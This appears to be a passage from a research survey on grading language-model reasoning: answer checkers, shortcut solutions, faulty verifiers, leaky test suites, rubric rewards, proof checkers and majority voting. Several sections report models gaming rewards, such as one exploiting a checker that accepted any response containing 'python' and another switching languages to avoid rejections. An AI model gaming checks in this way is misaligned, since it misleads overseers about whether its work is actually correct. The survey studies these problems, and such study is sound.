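Drawing more samples did not close the gap between automatically graded and human-graded accuracy. The gap was widest for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but gets the right answer by luck in 1% of attempts. With 256 attempts, pass@N has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of counting the problem as solved.

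These models were from 2024, and the study excluded models trained to write long rationales. Ren and colleagues tested eleven newer models, but for a different fault. They counted a solution as a "hack" if the model replaced the expected reasoning with a shortcut at the step the problem was meant to test. Shortcuts included guessing a formula, recalling a likely answer and checking it against one fact, extending a pattern from a few cases, and searching numerically. A panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) voted on each solution without seeing the known answer, and no model voted on its own solutions.

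Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook and easy competition problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they do not measure how often a shortcut passes the answer check. Part of the rise comes from the weaker models included in the two harder groups. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

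The share of right answers that came from shortcuts runs from 8.2% to 44.1% across models on the harder problems. Ren and colleagues use it to calculate derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all questions on which the answer is right and the solution is not a shortcut:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − shortcut share of right answers)

| Model | Accuracy | Shortcut share of right answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
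|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reliability of that change depends on the panel's accuracy. PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and the panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

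Ren and colleagues call all their percentages lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts (40) than it wrongly flagged (32). That doesn't follow in general, because a panel with those error rates undercounts only where the true share is above about 30%, and most of the shares for right answers are lower. The labelled set also deliberately included extra flagged solutions, so its error rates don't apply directly to the full collection. Correcting for this raised the estimates from an earlier single-model judge (for example, from 31% to about 37% in mathematics). But the correction covered right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't show whether the figures for right answers are too low.

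### Is numerical search a flaw?

In one of the study's main examples, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. They add that the model verified only that its primes multiplied to the given number.

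For this problem, though, a match is enough. Every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so if six primes have the right product, they are the correct six. The rationale is valid and would satisfy someone who needed the primes, but it is weak evidence of the skill in number theory that the benchmark is meant to measure.

Other examples fail on both counts. One model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it matched, but never computed the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its rationale gave no reason to rule them out. Another model was asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It wrote that it had seen the result before and added two lines of justification.

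The dispute over numerical search barely affects the totals, because numerical search accounts for only 9.1% of the shortcuts in mathematics and 1.4% in each of physics and chemistry. Guessed formulas and guessed answers together make up 69% of the shortcuts in mathematics, and most of those would also fail an ordinary test of validity. A separate judge that looked only for wrong steps found at least one in 85% of the shortcut solutions with right answers. It also found at least one in 53% of the clean solutions, so its standard was strict.

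The researchers also instructed three models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they had no rigorous solution. Under the strictest wording, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and abstentions rose from 0% to 22.5%, but derivation-adjusted accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from shortcuts, although the instruction evidently suppressed some sound solutions too.

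### When the check itself is wrong

The check itself can also be wrong, either rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. When rule-based programs check mathematics answers, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. But they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers, because a model can write the same answer in many ways.

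Checking programs reject many more right answers when the answers are less uniform. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three widely used programs on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset of general science questions, and found that they accepted 35%, 47% and 58% of the right answers. The same output from a model that was right on 60% of such questions would score about 21% with the strictest program and 35% with the most lenient.

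Small choices in how a checker is configured have large effects on its results. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the known ones but written differently. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. The same audit found a program that accepted answers off by one whenever the known answer was 10,000 or more. Changing only the rule for extracting the answer can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

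*TinyV* (2025) examined the answers such programs reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *TinyV* identifies language as the largest cause, mainly where the known answer or the model's answer contains ordinary words, followed by differences in formatting and notation. It proposes a small model that rechecks rejected answers. Using this model during training raised the trained model's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

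Sometimes the known answer is wrong, so a model that solves the problem correctly gets 0, and improving the comparison can't help. The experts who labelled solutions for Ren and colleagues found wrong known answers or impossible problem statements in about 3% of the questions. In HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are faulty.

How much these errors damage training depends on whether the model can exploit them. Random errors mostly slow learning. A model can learn to avoid wrong rejections, and Gupta and Joshi describe one that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. Wrong acceptances are more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

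### Incomplete tests for code

A programming task has no single known answer, so developers run programs against tests. A wrong program can pass if none of the tests exposes its mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training. MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

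The model rewarded by the original tests produced 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the extra ones. Some of these programs may still be correct, because the extra tests have defects too. Some reject correct code, use inputs the task does not allow, require one of several reasonable conventions, or run out of time. Zhang therefore classified every program under written rules and revised the rules as new defects were found. The share confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%.

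Each revision could only remove programs from the "wrong" group. Zhang therefore trusts the last figure more than the earlier ones, but for the same reason another revision could only lower it again. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because a few tasks supply many of the programs. In about half of the cases where the stricter tests reversed the original result, the audit did not confirm an error in the program.

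In a preregistered analysis, Zhang compares the two models on tasks outside the training set. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the model trained with the extra tests led by only 0.20 points, and the analysis rules out a lead above 0.75. The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and they did not become more common over 400 training steps. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models and short runs. A model able to search for gaps in the tests could behave differently. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

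Weak test suites are also easy to find before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would have the most questionable passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Do outcome rewards improve rationales?

Training on an outcome reward may not improve the reasoning. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models beat their untrained versions on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the untrained versions caught up and even overtook them. Training seemed only to make the model more likely to give answers it could already reach.

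Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that many attempts also give an untrained model many chances to be lucky. One such model got an AIME problem right by assuming, without support, that a rhombus was a square. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the rationale are right. Suppose a model writes G solutions, of which C have the right answer and D have the right answer and a valid rationale. With "n choose K" for the number of ways to pick K items from n:

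Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

For the four ticket solutions, G is 4, C is 2 (A and B) and D is 1 (A). Drawing two of the four at random gives a Pass@2 of 1 − 1/6, or 83%, and a CoT-Pass@2 of 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Process accuracy is the ratio D/C.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on outcome rewards. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model read each rationale three times and judged whether it was valid. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, DAPO-Qwen-32B had the higher CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024, although Qwen2.5-32B caught up with or overtook it on ordinary Pass@K. Its lead on CoT-Pass@K was small on the easier benchmarks MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. Wen and colleagues also did their own training run, in which CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024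 rose within the first 20 steps.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof. They analyse GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same question. The difference, divided by the group's standard deviation σ, is the solution's advantage, and training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Let p be the share of valid rationales, α the chance that a valid one reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for an invalid one (g in the formula for process accuracy). In a large group the average advantages are:

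- valid rationales: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- invalid rationales: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so valid rationales become more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail when a model has learned a flawed reasoning pattern in pretraining that happens to produce right answers.

The theorem describes averages. In the ticket example, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so A and B each have an advantage of +1, and C and D each have −1. The valid rationale (A) averages +1 and the three invalid ones average −1/3, as the theorem predicts. But training reinforces B, which is invalid, as much as A. On this question, it would produce more of both in place of C and D, so process accuracy should stay at 50%.

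In the training run, process accuracy rose on both easy and hard questions. The theorem alone cannot explain this. One possible reason is that a habit of valid reasoning earns rewards on many questions, rather than on just one as a lucky route does. But the rise was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed rationales.

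The measurements also depend on a small judge model. Having it read each text three times reduces errors sharply only if the errors are independent, and the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes on the same text. The judge is also instructed to count missing steps as errors, so part of the trained model's lead could come from writing its steps out more fully. The lead is more credible because it was clearest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the untrained model's training data ended. Gains on older benchmarks can be illusory. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and that such gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

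Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, draw a more cautious conclusion from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K. GPT-4o translated each rationale into formal logic and tagged false premises, misapplied rules, miscalculations and formatting errors. A rationale without tags counted as locally coherent, a looser standard than the coherence criterion above. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its rationales were locally coherent. On problems that both it and the untrained model solved, 96% were, a higher share than before training. Samineni and colleagues stress that finding no errors in a rationale does not prove that the whole argument is valid.

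Even the claim about local coherence is weakly supported. The study counts a rationale as coherent only if its answer is right, so the untrained model scores 0% by definition on problems solved only after training. GPT-4o's tags matched human labels only 57.8% of the time, on a test set where tagging nothing would have scored 50% because half the rationales had no error.

Palandye and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset and found the opposite trend. Outcome rewards raised accuracy from 33% to 54%, while the share of logically well-formed rationales dropped from 56% to 40%. The rationale percentages are based on only 45 questions, so the drop is about seven rationales and could be due to chance.

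Wen and colleagues have the best evidence that outcome rewards can make valid rationales more common, at least on hard mathematics problems where models rarely reach the answer by luck. Their evidence that a right answer deserves more trust after training is weaker, because that depends on process accuracy and on the small judge's ability to tell A from B. Human labels for a few hundred AIME 2025 solutions, half from before training and half from after, would test the second claim directly.

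## Checking the rationale against a reference solution, rubric or proof checker

Checking the final answer cannot distinguish A from B. If the dataset includes a worked solution, a scorer can also compare the rationale with that solution. The earliest such scorers measured how similar the two texts were.

### Similarity to a human-written solution

The simplest measure is word overlap. ROUGE, a family of metrics from research on summarisation, counts the words or phrases that two texts share. Suppose A is the reference solution to the ticket problem, and consider one more rationale:

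- E: "At half price, four children cost the same as two adults. That makes four adult fares, and 4 × 12 = 48."

E is valid but takes a different route. The single-word version of ROUGE is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If numbers count as words and symbols don't, the scores are:

| Rationale | Valid? | Words shared with A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
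| C | No (one wrong number) | 14 of 15 | 0.93 |
| E | Yes | 7 of 20 | 0.40 |
| B | No (false positive) | 4 of 6 | 0.38 |
| D | No | 2 of 3 | 0.22 |

The copy with one wrong number scores more than twice as high as the valid alternative, which barely beats the false positive.

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, replaced word matching with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each step of the rationale gets an alignment score:

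align(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)] / 2

Here hᵢ is a step of the rationale, rⱼ is a step of the reference, and cos is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The Reasoning Alignment metric averages this score over the rationale's steps. The Missing Step metric finds the closest match in the rationale for each reference step and takes the worst of these matches.

Embeddings tolerate rewording better than word counts do, but they can miss a changed digit. Golovneva and colleagues tested this by damaging half of the reference solutions. With references available, ROUGE and most embedding metrics perfectly separated damaged from intact solutions for at least one type of damage in every dataset. That result means little because each intact solution was an exact copy of its reference. Any program that can detect a difference between two texts would have done as well.

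A harder version of the test compared each solution only with the question. Scores from standard embedding models then barely reflected random number changes in MATH solutions (the best correlation was 0.19). Fine-tuning on solutions corrupted in the same ways raised the correlation to 0.70. But on four of five sets of real model rationales, the standard embeddings tracked human error labels better than the fine-tuned ones.

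### Correlation with human judgement

The correlations in these studies are values of Somers' D. Among pairs of rationales that people rated differently, D is the share that the metric ranks in the same order as people did, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.8 means that the metric orders 90% of these pairs correctly.

Without references, ROSCOE's best correlations with human labels ranged from 0.54 to 0.82 across five datasets. Each of these is the maximum over many metrics and error types. He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, used four of the same datasets but asked how well scores track the overall quality of a rationale. Two of the four have human-written solutions:

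| Scorer | GSM8K | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE with references | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| ROSCOE without references | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt, no reference | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| SocREval (GPT-4 with a fuller prompt, no reference) | 0.82 | 0.58 |

References helped far more on GSM8K's arithmetic than on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and where answers can be explained in many ways. Part of the 0.81 may come from the final answer, because the rationales include it and people rated rationales with wrong answers markedly lower. Both reference-based figures also come from the ROSCOE metric that did best on each dataset, so a metric picked in advance would probably do worse. SocREval matched or beat these figures without any human-written solution, so there is little reason to use text similarity today.

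### Matching a graph of required steps

Scoring against a graph of required steps removes the dependence on wording. For the ticket problem, the graph could have four nodes: a child's fare ($6), the adults' total ($24), the children's total ($24) and the overall total ($48). Arrows show which results each node depends on. The scorer matches each step of the rationale to a node, counts the nodes reached and checks whether their inputs were established first. C reaches three of the four nodes, while B reaches only the last and establishes none of its inputs.

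The graph is also unaffected by differences in order that don't matter, such as whether the children or the adults come first. Text metrics handle these differences poorly. ROSCOE's embedding metrics did worst on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles made of facts and rules, and Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the many orders in which a valid solution can combine the facts and rules.

Few datasets come with such a graph. EntailmentBank, a set of science questions, includes a tree for each answer showing which facts combine into which intermediate conclusions. For computer-generated logic puzzles, the program that creates the puzzle can also record its derivation. Metrics of this type depend on the structure of a particular dataset, as He and colleagues note. Most mathematics datasets have only prose solutions, so someone would have to draw the graphs.

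A graph drawn from one solution still penalises solutions that take other routes. E never computes a child's fare or either subtotal, so it reaches only the final node, as B does. In a small puzzle with explicit rules, a program can avoid this problem by listing every legal derivation, but nobody can do that for an olympiad question.

### Rubrics built from a reference solution

A rubric lists what a good solution to one particular question must contain, and a judge model decides whether the rationale contains it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models turn reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 items. Each item has a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. The score is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight:

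score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 if not. A short rubric for the ticket problem might be:

- Charges each child half the adult fare (1.0).
- Finds the adults' total, $24 (1.0).
- Gives $48 as the final answer (1.0).
- Avoids charging for more or fewer than six people (0.9).

A scores 1. B satisfies only the third item, so it scores 1.0/3.9, or 0.26. C misses only the final answer and scores 0.74. E is a valid alternative solution, but it also scores 0.74 because it never works out the adults' total. It would score 1 if the second item read "includes both adults".

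The references made these rubrics more useful. On 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical advice, a model trained with reference-based rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference. A model whose judge saw the reference but no rubric scored 31.7%. These scores are for whole answers, not reasoning alone, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main evaluations. Gunjal and colleagues also found a relative gain of up to 7% over rubric-free grading on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where grading depends much less on a judge's opinion.

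In the best-performing version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10, without the formula. This avoids tuning weights but makes it harder to see which item lowered a response's mark.

A judge can also grade a rationale directly against the reference solution. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had failed in all 64 attempts, so an outcome reward would give it almost nothing to learn from. A copy of the model graded each rationale from 1 to 5 against a solution that the model being trained could not see. They instructed this judge not to fill in missing steps or correct errors.

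In one version, the judge grades the rationale as it stands after each step. The grades are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score for each step after the first is the change in the rescaled grade. If C's grades were 2, 4 and 3, the rescaled values would be 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5. The second step would score +0.5 and the faulty third step −0.25, so the error would not lower the correct second step's score.

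The first step has no earlier grade, so its reward is its own grade minus the final grade, which here also comes to −0.25. Xiang and colleagues chose this to keep the first step's reward on the same scale as the others, but it oddly penalises a sound first step whenever the rest of the attempt improves on it.

### The Rubric Reward Model

Mang and colleagues designed their Rubric Reward Model to discourage the six types of false positive they had catalogued. It works in four stages:

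1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. It sees the problem but no reference solution. The prompt asks for criteria that fit any valid method and describe observable actions. In the prompt's example, a student earns 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for the calculations and checks, and 3 for linking them to the conclusion. The researchers discard problems on which Gemini's own answer disagrees with the known one, which reduced 10,000 problems to about 9,000.
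2. Gemini grades solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics. A human review of 1,320 of these grades found 12 too high and 7 too low.
3. Qwen3-4B-Base learns to reproduce the grades. It first imitates examples, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − |predicted grade − Gemini's grade|/10.
4. The finished grader reads the question, the rubric and a new solution. Its grade, divided by ten, replaces the outcome reward in training a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base.

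The false-positive rate fell from 98.2% at a grade of 0 to 17.6% at a grade of 10, so even a full grade does not rule out a false positive.

The comparison model trained on an outcome reward with all other settings unchanged. The main metric, Verified Pass@1024, counts an attempt only if both its answer and its rationale are right, as CoT-Pass@K does. On AIME 2024 it was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. Miracle steps fell by 71%.

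Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the grades and verified the results, so part of the gain could come from the trained model learning to produce output that Gemini in particular scores highly.

Two pieces of evidence count against this explanation. Human annotators also labelled about 860 right-answer solutions from the two models. Of the solutions they judged invalid, Gemini had accepted 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the outcome-trained model, so if anything it was more lenient towards the outcome-trained model. Ordinary Pass@1024, which doesn't depend on Gemini's grading of the rationales, also rose from about 58% to 84%, going by the gaps the paper reports between the two metrics.

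But the human labels provide little evidence that a right answer from the rubric-trained model deserves more trust than one from the outcome-trained model. People judged 304 of the rubric-trained model's 457 right-answer solutions valid, a process accuracy of 67%, compared with 251 of 403, or 62%, for the outcome-trained model. The gap could be chance. Most of the labelled solutions were to problems easier than AIME, and rubric training may matter more on AIME problems. Still, the gain in Verified Pass@1024 seems to come largely from the rubric-trained model solving more problems.

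The size of both headline results is also uncertain. Verified Pass@1024 counts a problem as solved if Gemini wrongly accepts even one solution. If its mistakes are independent and occur at a rate of 8 in 152, Gemini would have a 66% chance of accepting at least one of twenty invalid solutions with the right answer. The 71% figure leaves out every solution that received full marks from Gemini under the rubric, so it misses any miracle steps in those solutions.

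The experiment also does not establish that the rubrics caused the improvement. It could have come from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics, which influences the reward, or from the partial credit the reward gives on problems where every attempt fails. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Gemini as a grader without rubrics, because of the cost.

### Formal proof

A proof checker applies the strictest standard. The model writes its argument in a formal language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the premises by fixed rules. The checker needs no reference solution, so formal versions of A and E would pass, while B, C and D would fail.

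*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean 4, a proof language, to train models on logic questions. Each question gives facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Before answering, the model tries to prove the statement, tries to prove its negation, and explains why neither proof may be possible, each in a separate line of reasoning.

The reward for the final answer applies to the whole response, while each line of reasoning gets its own reward that applies only to its text. The reward for a line depends on whether it reaches the right conclusion, agrees with the final answer and, for the first two lines, has a proof that Lean accepts. A faulty proof lowers that reward even if the answer is right. The third line has no formal check, because failing to find a proof does not show that none exists.

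Average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks rose at each stage:

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original questions | 80.7% |
| Questions translated into Lean | 90.0% |
| Translation and training on random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translation and training on the answer and format | 92.7% |
| Translation and training with the separate rewards added | 93.7% |
| Full system, with up to three repairs of failed proofs | 96.5% |

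The separate rewards added one percentage point, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions, which is modest evidence that checking the reasoning improved training. Translation and repair contributed more. The evaluation counted only correct answers, so it doesn't show how much more often the rationales were valid.

### Right verdicts without a proof

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five recent models 200 pairs of short programs in two invented languages and asked them to prove that the programs in each pair behave identically. One language has unfamiliar symbols, and the other also reverses the conditions on branches and loops. Each proof relates fragments of one program to fragments of the other, and software checks each claim and the links between claims.

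The models gave the right verdict on 90.6% of tasks when they could explain themselves in English, but their first formal proofs passed on only 56.4%. The 90.6% overstates their ability, because every pair was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

One pair of programs shows how a formal check can catch a flawed argument for a correct answer. Both programs process a row of pixels and reset two variables between pixels, but one resets them at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent and argued that the variables have the same values in both programs at the start of every loop pass. This is false, because on the second pass of one test run, one variable is 0 in the first program and 5 in the second. When Opus later wrote a formal proof, it replaced this claim with one that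 covers the period between the two resets.

An argument can also fail when all its claims are true. In 542 first attempts, a solver (a program that tests logical claims) confirmed every claim the model had left as an assumption. In 32 of these attempts, a link between claims was still false, usually because one fragment did not guarantee what the next one needed.

With feedback from the checker, the share of tasks with an accepted proof rose from 56.4% to 79.7%. Better reasoning explains only part of this rise. Of the 436 proofs rejected at first, 170 failed because the software could not read them, and 126 of those 170 tasks ended with an accepted proof. The models also had up to three attempts at the whole proof, and the study did not compare this with three attempts without feedback. The published counts imply that about 70 tasks went from an accepted proof to a rejected one, which keeping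 the first accepted proof would prevent.

An accepted proof may also contain little of the model's own reasoning. Models could assume a claim without proving it if the solver confirmed it. Such assumptions covered 94% of the program statements in GPT-6-Luna's accepted first attempts and 16% in GPT-6.1-Sol's. Thirty-eight of GPT-6-Luna's 81 accepted first attempts derived nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of assumed statements next to the acceptance rate.

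### Does the formal statement match the question?

A proof checker verifies that a conclusion follows from the formal premises, but it doesn't check whether those premises match the original question. If a translation of the ticket problem omits the half-price rule, Lean will accept a proof that the party pays $72, and D will count as valid even though it solves a different problem.

Lean detects some bad translations. In Chen and colleagues' system, the share of translations that passed Lean's checks rose from 58.0% to 99.6% over successive repairs, while the share of successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. Passing means that the declarations and types are in order, but a translation that leaves out a rule can also pass. For questions with a true or false answer, the researchers also required a proof before including them in the dataset. This removes translations from which the known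 answer doesn't follow, but a wrong translation can still lead to the right answer, just as a wrong rationale can.

Programs are already formal, so the gap is much narrower for them, but it still exists. The invented languages use whole numbers of any size and loops of any length. The solver represents numbers with a fixed number of bits and follows each loop for a limited number of rounds, so it checks only a bounded version of the claim.

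The written rationale can also differ from the proof it accompanies. A model could submit a valid Lean proof with a muddled explanation in English, and the checker would pass the proof without examining the explanation.

### Errors and gaps in the reference

The effort needed to produce references limits where all of these methods can be used. Human-written solutions take skilled labour. Generated rubrics take less effort, and Mang and colleagues estimate one Gemini call per problem, compared with about 200 for Gemini to grade every step of ten solutions. But their method has no rubrics for problems that Gemini gets wrong, because it filters them out.

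The filter also checks only Gemini's answer. On the challenge questions described earlier, 8 of Gemini's 27 correct answers were false positives, so a matching answer does not guarantee that Gemini can write a sound rubric. If the rubric requires a false step, a valid rationale loses marks and training reinforces the error. The harm from an incomplete rubric is harder to notice, because a rationale gets full marks when its mistake falls outside the criteria.

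These problems can worsen during training. The Rubric Reward Model stays fixed while the model it grades improves, and Mang and colleagues warn that it may start to undervalue valid reasoning unlike anything in its own training data. As a safeguard, people can read a sample of low-scoring solutions with right answers to find valid alternatives such as E, and a sample of full-mark solutions to find what the rubric leaves out.

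## Scoring by agreement among sampled answers

Many questions have no known answer, worked solution or rubric. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, can score answers to these questions using only the model. A program samples many rationales for the same question, with enough randomness that they differ, and extracts the final answer from each. It returns the most common answer and uses that answer's share of the samples as a measure of confidence.

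Scoring by agreement gives each rationale the score of its final answer, so A and B get the same score. Confidence in 48 would be just as high if every vote for it came from reasoning like B's.

### When voting helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each independent sample is right with probability p. Five samples produce a right majority if at least three of them are right:

P(right majority) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

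At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. At p = 0.4 it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. With 25 samples, voting gives accuracies of 85% and 15%, because it more often selects the answer the model is most likely to produce, whether or not that answer is correct.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If a model gives the right number 40% of the time and its errors are spread over many other numbers, the most common answer will usually be right. On a yes/no question, every error is the same wrong answer, so the right answer needs more than half of the votes to win.

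The formula applies to a single question. Applying it to a model's average accuracy on a dataset assumes the model is equally likely to be right on every question. But all the samples come from one model, with the same gaps in its knowledge and the same tendency to misread certain phrases, so if one sample gets a question wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. Suppose p is 0.9 on half the yes/no questions in a dataset and 0.3 on the other half. Average accuracy is 60%, as before. Five votes raise accuracy to 99% on the first half but lower it to 16% on the second, for an average of 58%. Thousands of votes would lower the average to 50%.

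Sampling more answers averages out random errors but not errors the answers share. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

### Comparing the rationales as well as the answers

Rationales that reach the same answer may give conflicting facts to support it. Xu, Diao and colleagues, in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, tested whether such conflicts reveal wrong majority answers. Their benchmark, R2PE, has about 38,300 cases from eight datasets and six language models. Each case consists of a question, five sampled rationales and the majority answer, which is wrong in 47% of cases.

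The baseline counts how many of the five answers agree. It flags the majority answer as wrong if fewer than three agree, or if the five are not unanimous on a yes/no or multiple-choice question. When asked for the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*, GPT-4 answered "American" four times and "Canadian" once, so the baseline accepts "American". The correct answer is "Canadian", and the rationales contradict one another about who the actor was.

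To catch such cases, Xu and colleagues compute a process score:

1. Take two of the five responses. For each sentence in one, a small language model estimates the probability that each sentence in the other supports it, minus the probability that it contradicts it. Keep the best match.
2. Take the lowest of these best matches as the score for the pair, so that one unsupported sentence is enough to lower it.
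3. Average over all pairs, in both directions. The result lies between −1 and 1.
4. Rescale the number of agreeing answers to the same range (five of five becomes 1, four becomes 0.6, three becomes 0.2) and average it with the result of the third step.

The method flags the majority answer if the final score is below 0, or below 0.4 for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On free-form questions, it never flags a unanimous answer, even when every sample makes the same error, because the average of 1 and a number above −1 is always positive.

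The process score had a higher F1 than the count in all 45 combinations of dataset and model, by an average of 5.1 points. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of wrong answers that get flagged. The gain was largest on two datasets that require combining facts from several documents (7.0 points on HotpotQA and 9.8 on 2WikiMultihop) and smaller in mathematics (4.2 on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH). Part of the gain comes from flagging more answers, and a measure that doesn't depend on the flagging threshold rose by only about 3 points.

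The compared texts include the final answers as well as the rationales. When Xu and colleagues removed the answers, the advantage over counting on HotpotQA disappeared for two of the five models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, and shrank or stayed the same for the other three.

Where the two methods disagreed on GPT-4's HotpotQA answers, the process score caught 68 wrong answers that the count had accepted, but it also flagged 53 right ones. Of those 53 false alarms, 18 came from the small model that compares sentences, 14 from extra but correct information in some rationales, and 7 from different valid routes to the same answer. A and E could trigger this last kind of false alarm.

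In the remaining 14 cases, the rationales did conflict although the answer was right. R2PE counts these as mistakes because its target is the answer. For checking whether the reasoning is valid, they are successes, since two contradictory rationales cannot both be true. But the process score is for all five rationales together, so it doesn't show which one is at fault.

The score is useful for deciding which answers to recheck. Xu and colleagues took an existing method that looks up documents and corrects the rationales behind doubtful answers, and replaced the count with the process score. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 52.6% on HotpotQA and from 60.6% to 63.4% on 2WikiMultihop. The supplied documents always included the right ones, so the gains would probably be smaller with a real search system.

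### The majority-vote reward

Agreement can also replace the known answer in training. The majority-vote reward gives 1 to each sampled solution that ends in the group's most common answer and 0 to the rest. When the majority answer is correct, these rewards are the same as those from an outcome reward, which compares each final answer with the known one.

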